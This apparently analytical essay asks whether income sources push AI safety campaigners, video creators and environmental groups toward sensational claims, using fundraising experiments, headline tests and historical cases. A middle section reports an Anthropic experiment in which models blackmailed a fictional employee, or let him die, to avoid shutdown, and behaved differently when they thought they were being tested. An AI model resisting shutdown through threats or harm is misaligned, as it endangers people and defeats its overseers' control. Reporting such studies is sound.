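Such null results may occur because an appeal can win sympathy and arouse suspicion at once. *Facial Emotion in Charity Ads* (Koutsoupia, 2026) summarises experiments by In-Hye Kang, Marijke Leliveld and Rosellina Ferraro that showed people charity advertisements with sad, neutral or happy faces. Sad faces made viewers more sympathetic but also more inclined to feel manipulated. The two reactions cancelled out, so donations did not change, but viewers thought worse of the campaign. The damage was smaller when the sad face took up less of the advertisement. If frightening appeals work the same way, a watchdog could harm its reputation without raising more money.

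The best evidence on the other side comes from public television. Robert Fisher and colleagues examined 4,868 appeals in one station's fundraising campaigns and found that appeals to negative emotions raised more money than pitches about what donors would get in return, according to Live Science's *The Key to Fundraising*. But the researchers did not randomize when each appeal aired. If the station used its most emotional pitches when the most people were watching, those pitches would have raised more money regardless of their content.

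### After the 2016 election

Threatening events appear to raise much more money than threatening words. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 alarmed many supporters of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and similar groups. Within hours the ACLU sent out appeals, vowing in one to take Trump to court if he carried out certain campaign promises, according to Associated Press' *Trump Effect* (2016). Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care, received nearly 80,000 donations in three days. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Was the Trump Bump a One-Time Phenomenon for Charities?* reports that many of these "rage donors" were giving for the first time. Estimates of the surge vary, but one study estimated that contributions to liberal-leaning charities rose 155%, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rage Giving 2.0*.

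The surge was limited to progressive groups that worked on the issues at stake. The Women's Philanthropy Institute found that most charities received no more than they would expect in a year without an election. NonProfit PRO's *Women's Philanthropy Institute* attributes most of the progressive groups' increase to women. These groups received an average of $184 more in online gifts from women than from men in the week before the election, and $1,098 more in the week after. The figures cover only people who gave through the charity-rating site Charity Navigator, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Women's Online Donations to Progressive Groups Far Outstripped Men's After Trump's Election* notes. By 2018 ACLU supporters were no longer giving significantly more each year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2 Years Later, Fundraising's 'Trump Bump' May Have Stopped Growing* (2019).

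Nobody can separate the effect of the election from the effect of the appeals that followed it, because both reached donors in the same week. But the 155% rise is far larger than any the experiments produced, so wording probably explains only a little of it. An AI group may therefore gain more from a month of bad news than from its choice of wording. That would give it less reason to inflate a probability and more reason to present each new incident as an emergency.

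### How much, from whom, and for which claims

A 2% rise, as in the British experiment, would add €420 to the €21,000 that PauseAI sought in its December appeal. At that rate, a group would have to raise $15 million from its appeals to gain $0.3 million. In the invented case of the group with many small donors, exaggeration stops paying once the extra income falls below $0.1 million, the expected cost of exposure. The real effect may be larger than 2%, since the experiment could not measure the money precisely and tested only one email. A year of alarming emails might raise more, or it might exhaust readers.

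New donors seem to respond more to frightening appeals than established donors do. If so, young groups that need to build a membership should be more tempted to frighten people than groups with loyal supporters. These experiments provide almost no evidence about large donors, because a grantmaker reading a proposal is in a very different position from a voter opening an email.

All of the field experiments also used warnings about real events. The bills that NARAL Ohio listed were before Congress, and the governor did want to change the pollution rules. Supporters who can't check a claim will respond to its wording, so a false warning should raise about as much as an equally frightening true one until somebody exposes it. If so, the modest gains from frightening messages suggest that false ones would also bring modest gains. But the researchers changed only a few words or sentences at a time,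 and none of them quadrupled a stated probability.

Fundraisers may exaggerate even if it doesn't raise more money, because they act on what they believe donors respond to. Miller and Krosnick cite an analysis from the 1980s that found threats throughout political fundraising letters. Professionals who mail millions of letters may know something the published experiments didn't detect. They may also be copying one another, or trusting tests like the one in January 2012.

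An AI group could test honestly whether frightening appeals raise more money. It could send half its mailing list the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a survey of experts and the other half the highest estimate, with each labelled as the median or the highest. Both emails would be true, but the second would be sensationalist. If the second raised no more money than the first, the group would have no financial reason to use it.

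## Does living off an audience reward sensational claims?

A video earns advertising money when somebody clicks and watches, whatever they think of it afterwards, while an email appeal raises money only if the reader decides to give. Viewers choose videos by title and thumbnail, so if emotionally charged words win clicks, a creator has more reason than a fundraiser to use them.

### Headlines tested on readers

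Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, became famous for headlines that people found hard to resist. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, then showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. For *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues obtained the records of 22,743 of these trials, run from January 2013 to April 2015, in which visitors saw about 105,000 headlines more than 370 million times. Many trials varied only the picture, so the main analysis covers 53,699 headlines from 12,448 trials.

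Upworthy's visitors clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes to a low rate, so for a typical headline shown 100,000 times, one more negative word would raise clicks from 1,390 to about 1,422.

Words linked to fear slightly reduced clicks, although Robertson and colleagues had also predicted that these words would increase them. Sad words raised clicks a little, and angry words made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and clicking is private. Either way, the result on fear counts against one newsletter writer's explanation for the reach of Coxon's resignation post, that "fear sells".

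The trials probably understate how many clicks a determined headline writer can gain. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are mild beside "murder". Changing the whole headline also affected click rates far more than changing a single word. In one trial, 0.92% of visitors clicked on a headline that asked them to imagine being raped at work by someone their boss protected. Only 0.21% clicked on another headline for the same story, which asked them to give 12 minutes to support the troops. Robertson and colleagues picked that trial as an illustration, so it may not be typical. But an editor who tests several headlines for every story will keep finding such gaps and publishing the winners, without ever deciding to be sensational. The winner need not be less accurate, and in this trial it seems to have given more information about the story.

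Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks over the years, which Robertson and colleagues took as a sign that the style worked best while it was new. A channel that relies on shocking titles may therefore need increasingly shocking ones to keep getting the same number of clicks.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz's YouTube channel Species is the clearest example from AI. Spartz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, the video reached 10 million views. Advertising on a long YouTube video typically pays its creator a few dollars per 1,000 views, so that many views may bring in tens of thousands of dollars.

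Nolan's (2025) *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* describes the experiment, which Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers put 16 models from several developers, one at a time, in a fictional company and let them read its emails. The emails revealed that an employee was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

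In a more extreme scenario, the person who planned the shutdown was in mortal danger, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Most of the models would cancel it when they faced replacement and their goal conflicted with his.

Anthropic gave two caveats that matter for the title. Its researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually leave a model other options. They also called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived" and even less probable than the blackmail scenario. They still thought the similarity between models from rival companies pointed to a fundamental risk.

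Social Discovery's *Species*, a listing of the channel's videos, gives the video's current title as "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown". Read by itself, that title is false, because Anthropic had invented the victim, and few people who read "literally" will picture an imaginary employee. The title also leaves out the conflict of goals that was part of the set-up. Spartz could reply that a man who pulls the trigger of a gun he wrongly believes to be loaded has still attempted murder, which has some force if the models thought the scenario was real. According to the video, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of cases when it believed the situation was real and in only 6.5% when it believed it was being tested, but those figures concern blackmail, not attempted murder.

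The title that flopped also exaggerated by presenting a simulation as a real event. Its wording seems to be preserved in the heading of Spartz's list of references, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, but no model had blackmailed a real researcher. The change of word made the title more sensational because it moved attention from the experiment's main finding to the scenario that Anthropic considered less likely.

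People who clicked got a fuller account. According to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025), the narrator called the experiment a "sting operation" and told viewers that an explicit instruction cut one model's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. He also said that the researchers "didn't bias the models in any way" and that the prompts were "totally neutral". Nobody instructed the models to blackmail anyone, but he never mentioned that the researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives, which viewers most need to know to judge how often this would happen in an office.

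In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in this test. It added that training a model on situations very like a test can lower the blackmail rate on that test without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere, and that Anthropic's methods cannot yet rule out dangerous behaviour. The video's narrator told viewers in 2025 that these were "the very same models that you use today", and a video can keep earning money long after such a statement stops being true.

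Spartz thinks the new word brought in the 10 million views, but he had no comparison group of the kind Upworthy had. YouTube may have begun recommending the video for other reasons, or the subject may have become more topical. Nearly the same message can also reach very different numbers of people, as Coxon's post showed.

Like a fundraiser, though, Spartz acts on what he believes works. In March 2026 he released "It Begins: An AI Tried to Escape The Lab", which reuses the opening of his hit's title. He has since moved from covering industry news towards stories about how AI might take over the world, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". This is roughly what one would expect if audience revenue pushes a creator towards stronger claims. But the evidence is only a handful of titles, and creators can rename old videos, so current titles are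 not a reliable record of how the wording changed. The pattern also doesn't suggest that money gave Spartz his fears, since he was already making videos about AI's dangers when the blackmail video flopped.

In the invented example of a video channel, an inflated claim brought in $0.3 million. Advertising on one hit probably brings in much less, but the expected cost of exposure in the example was only $10,000, so inflating the claim would still be profitable. Spartz described the change of title openly to a newspaper, and he does not appear to have lost standing with other creators. The Frame Fellowship, which trains people to make videos about AI safety, lists Species among its mentors.

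### Clicks against subscriptions

Subscription income ought to weaken the temptation to sensationalize, because subscribers who feel cheated can cancel, whereas advertisers pay for the view either way. Miller and Krosnick guess that threats recruit supporters but don't keep them. If that is also true of readers, alarming them would be a poor way to run a newsletter.

People mostly pay for writers they already agree with, and may cancel if the writer's views change. Newsletter writers therefore have a reason not to report that a danger has shrunk if their subscribers are worried about AI, or that it has grown if their subscribers think the danger is hype. Subscription income could reduce sensational titles while making writers less likely to change their overall position.

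The Upworthy trials can't settle the question because their records include clicks but not return visits. A good test would compare each headline with its article at outlets that switched from advertising to subscriptions, both before and after the switch.

So far the evidence is only a suggestive contrast. The channel AI Explained, which sells a $9 membership through the subscription site Patreon and describes itself as "hype-free", covered the same Anthropic experiment under the title *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?* The episode's chapters cover what prompts the blackmail and whether the models notice that the scenario is artificial, and murder comes up only after about 11 minutes. But the episode also had a commercial sponsor, and sponsors, like advertisers, pay for large audiences. The title isn't especially calm, since it suggests that the viewer will be blackmailed. The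 presenter might also be just as careful on advertising money alone.

### When donors pay and viewers choose

Some campaign groups now pay people who have audiences instead of trying to build their own. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another creator in 2025 got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a science programme by the YouTube star Hank Green, which got 1.8 million. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one of its collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

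The Future of Life Institute has used its reserves from large gifts to fund 30 such projects since 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month, or about 3% of its total 2025 spending. In May 2026 it also made a $250,000 grant for the *AI Narrative Project*, which recruits storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

Sponsors of this kind choose the creator and the subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* looks for people who already have a following and want to raise awareness of AI risk. In September 2026 the institute gave priority to content about the industry's race to replace people, emerging harms and incidents, and loss of control over advanced AI. A video about a suspected danger that turned out to be small would not obviously fit any of these priorities. The institute requires creators to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform",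 but alongside that requirement it publishes no rule about who has final approval of a script.

Disclosure is more complicated when a campaign group pays for a video about its own cause. YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* describes a sponsorship as generally promoting a company's message without working it into the content, but in these videos the group's message is the content. A viewer who reads "sponsored by" may still take the argument for the creator's independent opinion, and in many cases it will be.

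The Frame Fellowship, which ran for eight weeks in San Francisco in early 2026, required its fellows, all experienced creators, to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. The rule was fairly loose, and a video about workplace automation counted as much as one about catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs.

The pressure to make sensational claims may come after a fellowship ends. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Frame's co-founder reports that 11 fellows made more than 260 pieces with an estimated seven million views, and that 60% of them went on to get funding or contracts from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and similar groups. One fellow, Mateus De Sousa, went from 20,000 to 200,000 average views per video, then got a job with another AI safety group and a year of funding from the institute. Fellows can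 see from this that getting more views on the right subject may lead to a living. Frame also planned a track that would place fellows with AI safety organisations to "amplify your messages", which would leave creators less independent than a grant does.

Frame may also be selecting more committed people. Most members of the first group were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *Meet the Fellows* lists past engagement with AI safety among the qualities the organisers looked for in the second group of 14. If later videos are more alarmed than earlier ones, this change in selection could explain it.

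Paying a creator directly might have freed them from the need to chase clicks. In practice the funders count views too. Mox, in *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an early pitch for such a programme, estimated that each dollar bought about 120 minutes of viewing and called this "attention arbitrage". Austin Chen, who co-founded Frame and works at the funding platform Manifund, wanted better estimates of what its video grants achieved, and he and the grantmaker Marcus Abramovitch set out to supply them in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Their measure can be written as

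views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message,

divided by the cost.

A misleading title could lower a video's fidelity rating, but the score multiplies that rating by audience size, so a large enough audience can make up for it. Suppose a more sensational title halves the fidelity rating and brings ten times the views. If nothing else changes, the score rises fivefold. The title would lower the score only if it cut the fidelity rating by more than 90%. Videos presumably get a higher alignment rating for conveying what the funder wants conveyed, which could mean accuracy or agreement, depending on who does the rating. The funders do publish the formula, so critics can dispute it.

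Creators do not always adopt their sponsors' opinions. Green took ControlAI's money for the SciShow episode but still told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". On his personal channel, he has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and a co-author of a book on AI and human extinction. He had a large audience before ControlAI sponsored him and could easily refuse the next deal, unlike a creator who needs the money to pay rent.

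Creators who ask donors for money sometimes promise restraint. In *Videos covering AI news and politics*, a funding pitch on Manifund, the applicant offers to acknowledge real concerns without exaggerating things like AI's water use "for rhetorical effect". That suggests the applicant expected donors to value accuracy. However, this promise was easier to make than a promise not to exaggerate the chance of extinction, because the proposed videos are about the threat of extinction and water use is a cause for other campaigners.

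Audiences do not necessarily want to hear about the most extreme danger. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. The finding predates Coxon's post, and opinion may have shifted since. But it implies that a creator who followed viewers' interests would have talked more about jobs than about extinction, and that donors were paying partly to move attention towards a danger viewers had not asked about.

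### Creators paid by the industry's side

Groups funded by the AI industry have also paid creators to raise alarm. In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter post summarizing a WIRED investigation. The brief, which included sample scripts about China stealing American jobs, came from Build American AI, a nonprofit with ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The agency sought out creators with left-of-centre audiences, and viewers were not told who was paying. *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, an IBTimes UK article, adds that the influencers were encouraged to raise dangers to data privacy and national security. These videos would make people afraid of a foreign competitor while reassuring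 them about American companies.

A larger operation pays influencers for results. In November 2026, Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in Model Republic, traced links that influencers had posted on X. Many passed through a tracking address that Dowdell connects to Urban Legend, a marketing company. He concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid over more than a year to promote articles about AI. The articles included defences of selling advanced chips to China and attacks on "AI doomers", and only three took a cautionary view of AI. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship.

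In a 2023 version of its terms, Urban Legend promised creators a fee for each tracked "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. Creators paid this way deliver a sponsor's message and earn more when more people respond to it. Someone paid per click to mock "doomers" gains from making them look as ridiculous as possible, just as Spartz gains from making an experiment look as deadly as possible.

Dowdell's findings warrant some caution. Model Republic appears to belong to The Midas Project, an AI watchdog with its own quarrel with the industry, and Dowdell inferred the payments from links without finding contracts. Urban Legend declined to comment. The comparison with the safety groups is also uneven, because most public information about their programmes comes from the groups themselves, while journalists and an opponent uncovered the industry's campaigns. On the evidence so far, the Future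 of Life Institute asks its creators to disclose who pays them, while Build American AI's lifestyle influencers did not disclose their funding.

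## What does the record of environmental groups show?

Many warnings from environmental groups are old enough for outsiders to have checked them, unlike forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Critics keep citing the same few mistakes, and three of the best documented concern an oil buoy, a chemical used on apples and Himalayan glaciers.

### The oil in the Brent Spar

In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in about 7,000 feet of water in the north-east Atlantic. Activists from the campaign group Greenpeace boarded it on 30 April. Their main argument was moral. According to the historian Hacke (2023), Greenpeace asked why Shell could throw its rubbish into the sea when ordinary people had to sort and recycle theirs, and feared that other companies would do the same. Schoon (1995) reported in *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* that Greenpeace relied almost entirely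 on Shell's published figures for the pollutants on board.

On 16 June Greenpeace said the buoy still held more than 5,500 tonnes of oil, against Shell's estimate of 100 tonnes. Four days later Shell gave way. The activists had lowered containers down vent pipes towards the storage tanks and concluded that oil filled the top 60 feet, but the containers had probably picked up oil trapped in the pipes. Greenpeace discovered the error while corresponding with the Norwegian surveyors Shell had hired to assess the buoy, and in September its UK director, Peter Melchett, apologised to Shell.

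Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995) quotes Melchett's letter. The activists could not sample two of the tanks because sludge blocked the vent pipes, and they sampled another in the wrong place. Melchett wrote that Greenpeace had often stressed that its results were "not definitive", but that on 19 June he had told Shell's board that the sampling showed a particular quantity. Strictly speaking, this was an exaggeration, even if unintended, because such limited sampling could not support a total for the whole buoy.

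Haste at the height of a campaign explains Greenpeace's mistake about the oil better than money does. Greenpeace depended on public support for its income, which was $131 million the year before, according to The Independent's *Better to blunder than to lie*. But neither Schoon nor Hacke reports any link between the oil estimate and a fundraising appeal. By June most of the governments that jointly protect the north-east Atlantic had already taken Greenpeace's side. A deliberate lie would also have been easy to expose, because if the campaign succeeded, the buoy would come ashore and somebody would measure the oil.

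Greenpeace lost the trust of supporters and journalists over the error, especially in Britain. The error did not settle whether Shell should have sunk the buoy. Two marine scientists told Greenpeace that a report commissioned by Shell was wrong to say that few species lived in the deep sea. Rice (1996), however, argued in *The beached buoy* that Shell had been right about disposal at sea, though for the wrong reasons. In 1998 the governments banned dumping steel installations in those waters.

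### Alar on apples

Growers sprayed apple trees with Alar, the trade name for daminozide, to stop the fruit from falling before it was ripe. Alar breaks down into UDMH, which causes tumours in laboratory animals. In February 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, published a study of 23 farm chemicals in young children's diets. According to Education Week (1989), the NRDC concluded that Alar put as many as one in 4,200 children at risk of cancer.

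The CBS programme 60 Minutes broke the story to 40 million viewers. According to NRDC's *All About Alar*, schools stopped serving apples and growers reported losses of $100 million. Three federal agencies replied in March that eating apples posed no "imminent hazard" to children.

NRDC's figure of one in 4,200 is about 240 in a million, roughly five times the lifetime risk of 49 in a million that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had estimated for the general population in January 1989. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends NRDC, explains some of the gap. The EPA had treated everyone as an adult, although children eat more fruit for their size, and NRDC used a smaller but more recent survey of what Americans ate.

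After the final animal studies came in, the EPA cut its estimate to 26 in a million, according to its decision in the Federal Register (1992). NRDC's figure was now about nine times the EPA's, though the two apply to different groups of people. The EPA still concluded that the risk in 1989 had been unreasonable and that it would have taken the same action. Alar's maker, Uniroyal, had already stopped selling it for food crops in June 1989 and given up the registrations that November, according to EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989).

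NRDC treats the 1992 decision as vindication. The American Council on Science and Health, which campaigns against what it considers needless health scares, called the episode a "man-made panic" and said no mainstream research suggested that traces of Alar had caused a single extra cancer. Both sides can be right about the facts they cite. The EPA estimated the human risk from mice that drank water containing UDMH, and it said its methods may overestimate risk because it designed them to avoid underestimating it. More than one in three Americans get cancer at some point, so no study of patients could detect another 26 cases per million people.

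Uniroyal also disputed the mouse studies. It argued that the highest doses had poisoned the animals and made the results unreliable, and it noted that rats fed large amounts of daminozide had not developed cancer. The EPA replied that the mice had died because their tumours ruptured, and that rats do not convert daminozide to UDMH as mice do. Judged by the EPA's later estimate, NRDC had overstated the risk, but it had real evidence of danger and a defensible reason for its higher figure.

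The reassurances were no more reliable. When the federal agencies issued their statement, the EPA and the apple industry estimated that growers had treated at most 5% of apples. About two months later, the EPA conceded that the share might be as high as 15%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*.

Of the three cases, Alar offers the best evidence about money. It comes from a memo by David Fenton, whose publicity firm NRDC hired in October 1988. The Wall Street Journal printed extracts as *How a PR Firm Executed the Alar Scare* (Fenton, 1989). The firm promised the story to 60 Minutes first, then arranged for the actress Meryl Streep to launch a parents' campaign a week later so that the media would have two stories. NRDC also sold its own book and set up a 900 number, which callers paid to use. Fenton wrote that the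 modest investment had brought NRDC "substantial, immediate revenue for future pesticide work".

*Fear Profiteers*, a hostile pamphlet, attributes to Fenton the blunter remark that he had designed the campaign so that revenue would "flow back to NRDC", but that line does not appear in the Journal's extracts. Fenton was also presenting the campaign as a model for other nonprofits, so he had a reason to play up how well it paid.

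The memo shows that NRDC planned to earn money from the publicity, but not that the prospect of money raised the estimate of one in 4,200. Streep had read preliminary results the previous autumn, and if they already contained a similar figure, the campaign publicized a finding NRDC had already reached. Fenton's methods fit sensationalism better than exaggeration. He set out to repeat the message until ordinary shoppers "could not avoid hearing it", and many of them concluded that apples were poisonous. According to the memo, NRDC had never recommended that schools ban apples.

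Apple growers spent more on publicity than most campaign groups can. Fenton reported that they hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton for $700,000 and put forward $2 million for advertising. People who cannot judge a toxicology study often argue about who paid for it instead. Fenton also called the American Council on Science and Health an industry "front group". Its head, Elizabeth Whelan, had already argued in The Wall Street Journal that no source of funding would satisfy the council's critics because they really disliked its conclusions.

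### The glaciers and the year 2035

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 at the present rate. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley et al., 2010) pointed out that this would require the glaciers to lose ice 25 times as fast as they had between 1960 and 1999. In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) expressed regret that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied to the passage.

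The passage cited a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation charity, and many journalists concluded that the IPCC had copied a campaign group. Cogley also traced the date to WWF, which had relied on a magazine story about an unpublished study that gave no date.

Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, traced the IPCC's passage to a different source. Its wording closely follows a 1999 article in Down to Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, and the IPCC's table repeats the magazine's arithmetic mistake. The Pindari glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year. Both the magazine and the IPCC divided by 21 years and got 135. WWF's table gives the correct rate, so the IPCC cannot have taken its figures from there. The IPCC first cited WWF in its final draft, after a reviewer complained that the section had only one source. Banerjee and Collins suspect that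 somebody noticed a similar passage in the WWF report and added the citation.

Part of the magazine's claim seems to have been a copying error. A glaciologist wrote in 1996 that the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions might shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The magazine printed 2035 and applied the figures to the Himalaya, where glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres. One IPCC reviewer asked how any ice could be left in 2035 if the glaciers had disappeared, but the authors kept both statements.

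Still, WWF had itself published the date, and WWF Japan (2010) accepted that it bore heavy responsibility. WWF's office in Nepal admitted "certain lapses and errors" to myRepublica. The underlying danger was real. Scientists were monitoring only about 600 of the region's 46,000 glaciers, but 95% of the monitored ones were retreating, according to Science News' *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*.

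The false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 spread because each writer trusted the previous one. WWF took the date from New Scientist, which was quoting a senior glaciologist. A charity that appeals to the public has a reason to prefer 2035 to 2350, since its readers will live to see the earlier date, but the IPCC published 2035 too, and it had no appeal to write.

### Who had a reason to check

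| Who gave the warning | Main source of money | How long the claim stood | Evidence that money shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace, on oil in the Brent Spar | Public supporters | 11 weeks | None reported |
| NRDC, on Alar | Donations, with sales tied to the campaign | NRDC still defends it | NRDC planned to earn from the publicity, but nothing shows that it changed the figure |
| WWF, on the glaciers | Mixed, with many public supporters | Nearly five years | None reported |
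| IPCC, on the glaciers | Governments | Nearly three years | None reported |

Funding models explain little of this. The IPCC did not need to alarm supporters to raise money, yet it published the most poorly checked claim of all. The three groups all appealed to the public for money, and none depended on a single large donor, as many AI groups do, so these cases don't show how that dependence affects a group's claims.

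The speed of correction depended more on whether someone had both a reason and the means to check. Shell had a reputation to defend, its own inventory and hired surveyors. No company stood to lose money from the IPCC's wrong date for a glacier. A glaciologist on another IPCC writing team says he warned the panel in 2006, before publication, but the date stayed in.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

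Three cases cannot show how often warnings turn out to be wrong. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that people had called *regulatory false positives*, in which a government regulates a danger that does not exist or overregulates a minor one. They wanted to test a common objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it. Critics say the principle leads to many false positives. The researchers found their cases by searching the policy literature and interviewing experts on regulation.

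They accepted four, given current knowledge and its uncertainties. These were the southern corn leaf blight (a disease of maize), swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, and the irradiation of food as a danger to consumers' health. They sorted the others into several groups:

- dangers that were real after all
- dangers on which "the jury is still out"
- alarms on which no government had acted
- cases in which critics had defined the risk too narrowly
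- cases in which reducing one risk meant accepting another

They concluded that fear of false positives was not a reasonable argument against precaution.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt but objected that Hansen and colleagues had counted many highly uncertain risks as real. He wrote that they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious upper limit as the true value, an ambiguous statistical association as proof of cause, or an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin in the soil would harm them. Cox argued that these standards could count a nonexistent danger as real, which might explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false alarms.

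The Alar case shows why his objection matters. If the EPA's estimate of 26 in a million is the true cancer risk, the ban prevented some cancers. If it is only an upper bound, as the EPA's description of its methods allows, the true risk could be much lower, and nobody has shown that it is above zero. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measurement while one counts Alar as a real risk and the other leaves the question unresolved.

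The four accepted cases are best read as a minimum. The share also depends on how the unresolved cases are counted. If half of the other 84 were still open, for example, false alarms would make up four of 46 settled cases, or about 9% instead of 5%. Even so, if false alarms were as common as critics suggest, a review of cases that critics had already called false alarms should have confirmed many more than four.

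The count is weaker evidence about advocacy groups, because it covers decisions by governments. If campaigners raise a hundred alarms, officials act on the ten best supported, and nine of those prove justified, regulation has a good record even if the other ninety alarms were baseless. Some of those ninety would be left out of the count, because Hansen and colleagues set aside alarms on which no government acted as not concerning regulation. A group could also state a real risk at ten times its true level without adding to the number of false alarms. Nor does the count separate warnings by who raised them. American health officials, for instance, led the response to swine flu in 1976 without needing pressure from campaigners.

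### Scientists who leaned the other way

Some critics accuse climate scientists of exaggerating to win attention and research money. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) tested that accusation in *Climate change prediction* by collecting studies that compared the IPCC's past projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than the IPCC's worst case. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release. The IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, but in the later reports Brysse and colleagues found either no bias or a lean towards understatement, which they call "erring on the side of least drama".

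The clearest example is the IPCC's decision not to estimate how much faster ice flow could add to sea levels. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Scientists had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than their models predicted, but they had no reliable way to calculate what would follow, so the authors assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant. Other scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. The authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could at the time, which may be true, but the result was still the least alarming of the options they had considered.

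Brysse and colleagues suggest two reasons why scientists tend to understate their findings. Scientists value restraint, so they tend to ask for more evidence before they accept a dramatic result. They also learn that people punish overstatement more than understatement. In February 1992, NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 the Arctic did have an ozone hole, as bad as some over Antarctica. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too calm.

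Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones the IPCC published. This is one person's recollection, and the overall evidence is modest. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge reviewing only a small part of all climate projections, and several of the studies they cite use overlapping data.

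These scientists competed for research grants, which their critics thought would make them alarmist, but they leaned toward understatement. So a need for money does not by itself produce alarm. The effect also depends on what the funder and the profession reward. A scientist who overstates a result can lose standing with the colleagues who review the next grant application, while campaigners answer to their supporters. This contrast fits the invented example of the well-informed funder, but it cannot show that the source of income makes the difference, because scientists and campaigners also differ in training and purpose.

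### The cases nobody hears about

Critics on the left have accused environmental groups of being too mild, and an early issue of the newsletter CounterPunch blamed their funding. It claimed that much of the mainstream movement depended on "corporate handouts", and that large foundations such as Rockefeller and the Pew Charitable Trusts put indirect pressure on groups that lived on members' dues, such as the Sierra Club. The article is a polemic, and the groups could have had other reasons for moderation, such as wanting officials to listen to them.

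The famous cases involving environmental groups are nearly all overstatements, because a group never has to retract what it left out. This would be true even if understatement were more common.

They are also cases in which somebody powerful had lost something. Shell abandoned its plan, the apple growers lost their sales, and opponents of climate policy had been looking for errors in the IPCC's work. Critics have no reason to publicize warnings that prove accurate. NRDC's study covered 23 chemicals, and only one of them is famous. RealClimate (2010), a website run by climate scientists, counted one or at most two genuine errors in the IPCC's 2007 report. Its writers were defending colleagues, so a hostile reader might have counted more, but the volume containing the glacier date is 938 pages long on its own.

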